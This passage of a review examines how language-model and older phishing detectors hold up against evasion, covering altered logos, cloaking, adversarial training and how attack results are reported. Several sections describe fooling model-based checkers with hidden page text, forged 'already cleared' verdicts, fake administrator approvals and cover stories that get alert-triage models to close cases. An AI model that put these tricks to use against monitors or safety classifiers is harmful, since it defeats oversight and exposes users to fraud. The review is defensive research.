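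Ji and Kim recommend setting the temperature to zero and using the screenshot as the main input, with the address and code as supporting context. The detector still needs the address for the last step of the check, but the address can lead a model to name the wrong brand. It may be better to ask the model for the brand first and then compare the domains with an ordinary program.

In *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection*, Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues (2025) had more success with examples, using eight in each prompt. One prompt covered the page's code and screenshot, and the other covered its addresses. The system flagged a page if the address analysis did, or if the page analysis did with high confidence. Compared with an earlier method without examples, F1 on 289 phishing and 311 legitimate pages rose from 0.91 to 0.93 for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.91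 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For GPT-4o, the gain is about nine more phishing pages caught. Its page analysis alone scored 0.84, below the earlier method, so the examples didn't help there. An instruction to label doubtful addresses as phishing raised the accuracy of its address analysis from 81% to 91%. The published scores imply that the full system flagged about 25 of the 311 legitimate pages, or 8%.

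The published prompts and answers also contain some poor reasoning. One example includes the claim that an address beginning with "https" lacks HTTPS. In another case, GPT-4o labelled a small car-electronics business's site legitimate but found it somewhat suspicious because its brand was not widely recognised and its design looked amateurish, traits that many honest small sites would share. Bhargude and colleagues did not test evasion.

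### PhishOracle: real pages with small changes

Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested evasion in *From ML to LLM*. Their tool, PhishOracle, downloads a legitimate page and adds a random selection of suitable features from a set of 17. Twelve change the page's content or behaviour, for example by adding a pop-up login form, disabling links or storing whatever the visitor types. The other five change its appearance, for example by fading, blurring, rotating or watermarking the logo. The tool also generates a look-alike address.

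They tested four detectors. The Stack model combines decision trees that use features of a page's address and code. VisualPhishNet compares whole screenshots with those of known brands, and Phishpedia compares logos. They prompted the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long superseded, once to name the brand and again to check the domain. The table gives recall on ordinary phishing pages and on PhishOracle's.

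| Detector | Ordinary phishing | PhishOracle pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stack model | 98.3% | 70.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 88.4% | 72.9% |
| Phishpedia | 81.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, reading the code | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini, reading the screenshot | 97.3% | 79.5% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the language model, Gemini, is more robust. With screenshots, it had the highest recall on the altered pages, but its recall fell by about 18 points, slightly more than VisualPhishNet's. With code, its recall fell by only six points, but it still caught fewer phishing pages than the Stack model and had lower precision. The results favour Gemini with screenshots as a detector, but they do not show that it is harder to mislead than every older detector.

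Phishpedia's precision also dropped, from 97% to 76%, because the second test had fewer phishing pages (170 instead of 909). The published figures are consistent with exactly 21 false alarms on the same 82 legitimate pages in both tests, and those 21 made up a larger share of the pages flagged in the second test.

The fall in recall is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The ordinary phishing pages were real ones from PhishTank, while PhishOracle's were altered copies of legitimate pages, with invented addresses, so the two sets differ in more than their logos. Running each detector on the same copies with and without the altered logos would isolate the logos' effect.

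In one failure that had nothing to do with the logo, Gemini correctly identified Yahoo from the screenshot but accepted signup-yahoo.com as a Yahoo domain. A list of Yahoo's real domains would have prevented this mistake, but someone has to keep such a list up to date.

Kulkarni and colleagues also showed screenshots to 52 students and IT professionals, with the address bar hidden. On average, the participants judged about 48% of the PhishOracle pages legitimate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that an attacker can alter a logo without giving the page away. But the participants could not compare the brand with the domain, as a careful visitor could.

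In a final test, the researchers put eight of the pages online and tracked for nine days whether 96 security products flagged them. On the first day, one product flagged one page. By the third day, 18 products flagged the Microsoft imitation and 16 flagged the Yahoo one, and the counts then stayed about the same. The test included no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so the delay may reflect how slowly these products find any new page.

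### Missing logos and misleading text

Attackers who use a language model to write their pages may not need to alter the logo. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models imitated the login pages of four brands. The brand's name appeared in the text of 84.4% of the pages, but only 18.2% had a recognisable logo. In 64 phishing kits used by criminals (ready-made sets of files for a fake site), the figures were 90.6% and 42.2%. A detector that matches logos has no logo to match on most of these pages, but a language model can still read the brand's name.

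The generated pages were often poor copies. People who saw them beside the originals rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5, and only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly also captured and stored a password. But a victim doesn't see the original alongside, so a page with a low similarity score could still deceive them.

Reading text also exposes the detector to hidden instructions and false explanations. Koide and colleagues tested this on the separate steps that many detectors use, by adding faint text to 40 page images. GPT-5 gave a wrong or unusable answer for five of the images when naming the brand, and for eight when deciding whether the page asked for a password. Sometimes a model named an invented organisation from the added text, and the detector would then look for that organisation's domain.

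Two earlier studies were more reassuring. *KnowPhish* (2024) tested phishing pages whose code included an instruction not to identify the brand, and reported some robustness. *PhishAgent* (2024) reported robustness to adversarial text in both code and screenshots. A plain instruction is a weaker attack than the false explanations that worked best for Koide and colleagues, so the older results may be due more to weak attacks than to robust detectors.

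### Borrowed domains and pages that hide

An attacker can also put a page on a shared service such as Google Sites, which has a reputable domain and hosts pages for many honest organisations. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such cases that Amazon uses on about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week. A language model chooses what to examine next rather than following fixed steps. It can examine the text, the screenshot, a single image, search results or the pages behind links and redirects. On addresses from social media, including shortened links and Google Sites pages, the detector caught a larger share of the phishing addresses than URLTran, the fine-tuned address classifier, which caught 80%.

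The browsing detector catches more phishing than PhishLLM, an earlier detector that compares brand and domain, but it also raises more false alarms. On two public datasets it caught 98.6% and 93.6% of phishing sites, and its published accuracy implies that it flagged about 12% and 28% of legitimate ones. PhishLLM caught 72% and 77% of phishing sites and flagged about 6% of legitimate ones on both datasets. Amazon can accept the extra false alarms because an outside service checks the flagged addresses, but a browser that relied on this detector alone would block too many legitimate sites to be usable.

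The system also stores its past investigations. If it finds enough similar cases, it returns their majority verdict without a new investigation. This saves time on repeated scams, but if the detector has wrongly cleared several pages from a campaign, those verdicts could lead it to clear later ones too. The researchers assume that attackers can't alter the memory directly, but attackers can still influence it by submitting pages that the detector misclassifies.

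A phishing site can avoid all of these checks by cloaking, which means showing scanners a different page from the one victims see. The server looks for signs of an automated visitor, such as its network address or browser settings, and sends it a harmless page or an error instead of the fake login form. A better model doesn't help, because the detector never receives the phishing page. Ji and Kim ran their crawler in a real browser partly to get past such defences, and they removed error pages by hand. GPT-4.1's 93.9% is therefore its recall on phishing pages that the crawler captured.

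## Adversarial training, and testing against an attacker who adapts

Training can prepare a detector for text that an attacker has altered, though it can't help with a page the detector never receives. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on examples altered to mislead it, with their correct labels. The developer can alter the words themselves or the numbers that represent them.

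### Two ways to alter a training email

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The Fast Gradient Method (FGM) makes the kind of shift that Raman and colleagues added to template tuning, moving these numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the loss (the training penalty):

δ = ε × g / ‖g‖

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number increases. Dividing *g* by its length, ‖g‖, leaves only the direction, and ε sets the size of the shift. Suppose an email consisted of two numbers and its gradient was (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so with ε = 0.01 the shift is (0.006, 0.008). The loss rises by about 0.05, and no other shift of that size would raise it noticeably more.

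The model then processes the shifted email as well as the original, and training reduces

total loss = L(e) + λ × L(e + δ)

where *e* stands for the original embeddings and λ sets the weight of the shifted version. The extra pass through the model roughly doubles the cost of training.

The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, so an attacker could not send them. Developers hope a model that tolerates small shifts will also tolerate a near-synonym. A misspelling is harder to tolerate because the tokenizer may split the word into different tokens, which changes the embeddings far more than FGM does.

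The other form of adversarial training alters the emails themselves. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) made altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails in their training set by swapping, replacing, deleting and inserting characters, then added the copies to the originals. A developer can also have a language model write new phishing emails. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes doing this, then asking the model questions about each email, such as how much flattery it contains, to give the email a phishing score.

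### DistilBERT with shifted numbers and random errors

Sajad U P (2025), in *Explainable Transformer-Based Email Phishing Classification with Adversarial Robustness*, combined FGM with training on altered emails. The study used a public collection of 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing, and set aside 15% for testing. During training, a program altered about 10% of the characters in 30% of the emails by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters. The test used the same kinds of change at three strengths. The table gives accuracy for four versions of DistilBERT.

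| Training | Unaltered | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| FGM | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Random errors | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The combined training improved accuracy at every attack strength and did not reduce it on unaltered mail. Nearly all the benefit came from training on random errors. With 20% of characters altered, this raised accuracy by 37 points, and adding FGM raised it by another 1.6 points, or about 45 emails in a test of 2,800. Sajad U P used a single random seed, so another run might give a different figure for FGM. An earlier version of the paper used FGM alone and said it significantly increased resilience, while the revised version describes its effect as marginal.

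The largest gains are on emails so garbled that few people would believe them. Changing 20% of the characters in the library's subject line, "Your library card expires on Friday", could produce "Yor lbr8ry cxrd expirs oqn Frday". The combined training gained three points when 5% of characters were altered, a level at which a five-letter word still has a 77% chance of being unchanged and the message might pass as carelessly typed.

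Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the detector made. A detector that labelled every email legitimate would have scored 60.7%. Ordinary DistilBERT scored 54.5% on the most heavily altered mail, so it must have flagged at least 10% of the legitimate emails, even if it missed all the phishing. Because an attacker alters only phishing, it would be more useful to report recall on altered phishing and false alarms on unaltered legitimate mail.

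Sajad U P repeated the experiment on 15,000 emails from CEAS_08. Accuracy on emails with 20% of their characters altered rose from 67.6% to 95.7%. Sajad U P calls this cross-domain validation, but the models had been trained on part of the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would handle unfamiliar mail.

The accuracy tests used random errors as their only attack. Sajad U P acknowledges that the training does not fully cover paraphrasing or changes chosen to mislead the model. In one published example of this gap, the detector missed a phishing email that mentioned a "minor issue" with a subscription renewal and politely asked the reader to review an attachment. The email contained no misspellings, threats or deadline.

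### PEEK: phishing written to train detectors

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, tried to supply detectors with more varied phishing to learn from. Their system works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, learns to write phishing from real examples and topic keywords. A second network learns to tell its emails from real ones, and each network improves in response to the other.
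2. ChatGPT scores the generated emails out of 10, and the system keeps those it classifies as phishing.
3. A program finds emails that differ from the rest and groups them by topic and persuasive technique.
4. The new topics go into the prompts for another round. The researchers ran two rounds.

According to the abstract, PEEK raised the share of usable emails, meaning those ChatGPT judged to be realistic phishing, from 21.4% to 84.8%. The 21.4% comes from Llama before any training on phishing, so the comparison makes the competition between the two networks look more effective than it was.

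| Generator | Usable, familiar topics | Usable, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, not fine-tuned | 21.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.6% | 58.1% |
| PEEK | 84.8% | 88.1% |

On familiar topics, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 59 of the 63 points gained. PEEK's lead is much larger on new topics, but it is only seven or eight points when two other classifiers check the same emails.

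The filter in the second step also works against the system's purpose, because it discards any generated phishing email that is too subtle for ChatGPT to detect. A detector trained on the remaining emails therefore gets few examples of the phishing that language models are most likely to miss.

### Gains against four attacks

Chen, Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three phishing detectors on PEEK's emails. Before and after the fine-tuning, they attacked each detector with TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms, and with Pruthi and DeepWordBug, which alter characters. The table gives the published attack success rates.

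| Attack | SQ, before | SQ, after | ALBERT, before | ALBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.2% | 19.6% | 96.0% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 19.6% |
| PWWS | 74.2% | 39.0% | 85.4% | 65.2% | 31.1% | 28.1% |
| Pruthi | 19.0% | 3.5% | 51.8% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 36.8% | 18.8% | 67.2% | 40.9% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

Every attack success rate fell, but PWWS's fell only slightly against RoBERTa, and PWWS still reversed most of ALBERT's correct answers. PEEK's emails were new phishing rather than copies altered by these four attacks, so this test is fairer than one in which the same program alters both the training and test emails.

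Some of RoBERTa's gains disappear on recalculation. Before training, all the published rates agree with the formula

attack success rate = (accuracy before attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before attack

After training, RoBERTa's accuracy was 90% on unaltered mail and 55% under PWWS, which gives an attack success rate of 39%, up from 31% before training. By the same formula, DeepWordBug's success rate was 15% both before and after. By this measure, RoBERTa became harder to mislead with TextFooler but not with PWWS or DeepWordBug. It did label more altered emails correctly than before, mainly because it had become much better at labelling unaltered ones.

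Before training on PEEK's emails, RoBERTa and ALBERT were only 54% accurate on unaltered mail and SQ only 32%, so training on almost any suitable phishing emails might have helped. The best evidence that PEEK's emails were unusually useful is a comparison with IWSPA 2023, an older set of synthetic phishing emails. After training on that set, RoBERTa was 86% accurate on unaltered mail in the TextFooler test, but the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 20% after training on PEEK's emails.

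The researchers also chose learning rates separately for each attack. For example, they trained RoBERTa at one rate for the two synonym attacks and another for the two character attacks. A mail provider can't retrain its detector to suit the attack in each incoming email, so a single version of the detector should be tested against all four attacks.

The study also tested three other models on distinguishing phishing written by people from phishing written by language models. They reached an F1 of 0.99 after training, but their scores don't measure how well they separate phishing from legitimate mail.

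### Adapting by prompt alone

A prompted detector can adapt without any change to its weights. In *Prompt Engineering for Detecting Phishing*, Young, Larson and Thornton had Mistral 7B write emails around real web addresses, both phishing and legitimate. Either Phi-4 or Llama 3.3 then classified the emails in small blocks. Whenever accuracy on a block fell below 90%, a program used labelled emails from that block to rewrite the detector's instructions for the next one.

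Phi-4's average accuracy over nine blocks rose from about 57% to 80%, and Llama 3.3's from about 70% to 79%. Phi-4 had labelled every email phishing under its original instructions, so the new ones mainly led it to pass some legitimate emails. Llama 3.3 also raised fewer false alarms, but its average recall fell from 99% to 84%, and its F1 dropped in three of the nine blocks. Judging by the percentages, each block had about 30 emails, so a single email changes accuracy by more than three points.

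Young and colleagues call the arrangement adversarial, but only the detector adapted. The generator never learned which emails had fooled the detector, and they leave that to future work. A much simpler classifier that used only the web addresses was right 97% to 100% of the time in each block. In later systems, both sides adapt. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes MultiPhishGuard, which adjusts the influence of five model roles for each email and improves through repeated rounds of attack and defence.

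### Training and testing on the same attack

The DistilBERT results show that a defence's apparent strength depends heavily on the test. Against random errors, training on random errors gained 37 points, while training on shifted embeddings gained six. If the test had used only training on random errors, the detector would have seemed generally robust, even though an attacker could rewrite the email instead of making typing errors.

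Chiper and Ionescu report that adversarial training substantially improved their detectors, but they used the same DeepWordBug changes for training and testing, and the training copies had twice as many altered characters. Their models also read only the first 1,500 characters of an email. An attacker who knew this could fill those characters with harmless text and put the request after them, and training on misspellings would not help the models detect it.

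Attackers can often defeat other kinds of detectors too, just by rewriting the attack in response to the defence. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a simple automated rewriter got almost every prompt injection past two publicly released detectors.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss a weakness that appears only in another task. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested Jev, the low-cost decision model, with forged statements that an earlier check had cleared the text. These had no effect when Jev screened prompts for a chatbot. When it screened emails for phishing, one forged verdict made it miss 24% of the phishing it had previously flagged, and combining two forgeries made it miss 29%. Claims of an administrator's approval worked 3% to 5% of the time. Another attack had no effect on Jev but made Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught.

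### Twenty attempts instead of one

Most experiments give the attacker one attempt per email. When Hasan and colleagues had phishing emails rephrased, 4.2% got past GPT-4o. If every new version of an email had an independent 4.2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passed would be 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58%. One success may be enough, because the attacker can then send that version to everyone behind the same filter.

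The calculation depends on independence, which the experiment did not test. The 4.2% is an average over 189 emails, each rephrased once. The table shows three situations that would produce that average.

| Situation | Emails that pass at the first attempt | Emails with at least one pass in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of every email has a 4.2% chance | 4.2% | 58% |
| One email in ten has a 42% chance each time, and the rest have none | 4.2% | 10% |
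| Some emails always pass, and the rest never do | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Distinguishing these situations requires repeated attempts on the same emails. The results from Toth and colleagues suggest some dependence, because Qwen let certain phishing emails through in all seven versions.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used security alerts to measure how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. An attacking model added text to records of a computer attack, checked whether the target model closed the case as harmless, and tried again if it had not. Against Flash-Lite, a small model, it succeeded in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have reached about 86%. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt and gained nothing from three more, although independent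 attempts would have reached about 52%. Some cases were evidently much easier than others. The successful text consisted of cover stories, such as a note that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair, rather than instructions.

These results come from only 27 cases for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4, so the percentages are rough. They also don't show that independence is the worst case, because an attacker who learns from each verdict may improve, as happened when Tan and colleagues tuned emails against Qwen3.7-Plus until it detected none of them.

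Repeated attempts can expose an attacker, because many similar messages from one source are a warning sign. A provider that links them can block the sender before a version gets through. This protection disappears if the attacker has a copy of the detector, or a similar model, and can test versions privately.

### No successes in 189 attempts

Grok-3 caught all 189 rephrased emails in the experiment by Hasan and colleagues. That result doesn't mean that its true miss rate is zero. With a miss rate of *p* and independent emails, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)¹⁸⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

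p = 1 − 0.05^(1/189) ≈ 0.016

so a true rate of about 1.6% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, twenty independent versions would have about a 28% chance of producing a pass. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the limit would apply only to the kind of rewriting they had tested.

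### What a fair test reports

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see and how many attempts it made with each email. The report should state both, and preferably give the success rate after the first attempt and after the last.

It should also separate emails that the detector missed before the attack from those it missed only after it. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 phishing emails, and an attack makes it miss 10 more. The total miss rate of 30% matters to the operator, but the attack reversed only 10 of the 80 correct verdicts, or 12.5%. For this reason, *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on models that look for flaws in software, excludes flaws that the model had already missed. *Same Attack, Different Judge* applies the same rule to phishing.

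If a study doesn't report a false positive rate, a detector that flags almost every email can look robust. ALBERT did in the PEEK study after it was trained on IWSPA 2023. The DeepWordBug attack succeeded against it only 18% of the time, compared with 41% when it was trained on PEEK's emails. But on unaltered emails it had an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74, which is what a detector would score by flagging every email in a test set that was 59% phishing.

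Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 50,000 emails and tested it on 275 altered emails from an earlier study, 163 phishing and 112 legitimate. Accuracy fell from 99.0% on ordinary emails to 63.6% on the altered ones. Most of the errors were false alarms. The detector flagged 85 legitimate emails (76%) and missed 15 phishing emails (9%). A much simpler word-frequency model had almost the same accuracy, at 64.0%.

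The 35-point fall therefore greatly overstates how well the alterations hid phishing. Recall fell only eight points, from 98.8% to 90.8%. The false alarms matter if honest senders write such text, but an attacker gains little by altering legitimate mail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not score the original versions of the 275 emails, so some of the errors may have occurred because the emails were unfamiliar to the detector, not because they were altered.

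### Whether the fraud still works

A phishing email altered to evade a detector must still deceive its reader. *Confidently Wrong* found that rewriting a prompt injection to look harmless to the detector also made the target model less likely to follow it. About one injection in six both passed the detector and worked. Similarly, softening the request in a phishing email could help it pass the filter but persuade fewer people.

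A test with people needs a baseline, because readers misjudge many phishing emails that nobody has rewritten. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, 30 participants each judged 146 emails. They labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate emails phishing. If a rewritten email fools a quarter of readers, the rewrite may not have made it any less convincing.

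Language models can also make phishing more convincing. The 70 participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated targeted phishing written by a language model as less suspicious than real examples from APWG and, on average, less suspicious than harmless emails. But ratings are only a rough guide to behaviour. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) chose what they would do with messages they knew were simulated, and the researchers caution that saying you would open a link is not the same as being observed clicking it.

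The table compares three phishing studies from 2026 on these points.

| | Ahmed and Pourmoafi | Koide and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker uses | No access to weights, training data or scores | Prepared messages on web pages | The target's handling of earlier emails |
| Attempts | One fixed set of 275 emails | 25 messages in eight places on each built page | 25 rounds of tuning |
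| Errors on legitimate items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results before the attack | Only on other emails | Yes, on the same pages | Yes, on emails from before tuning |
| Effect on people | Not tested | Not tested | A model judged realism |

Tan and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because their attacker adapts and they report false alarms as well as missed phishing. Small batches and easily recognised harmless emails still weaken their test. Koide and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover more adaptive attacks and that they measured the effect on models more directly than what people would notice. Showing volunteers the emails that got past each detector, mixed with the originals and ordinary mail, would reveal how many of them would also deceive people.
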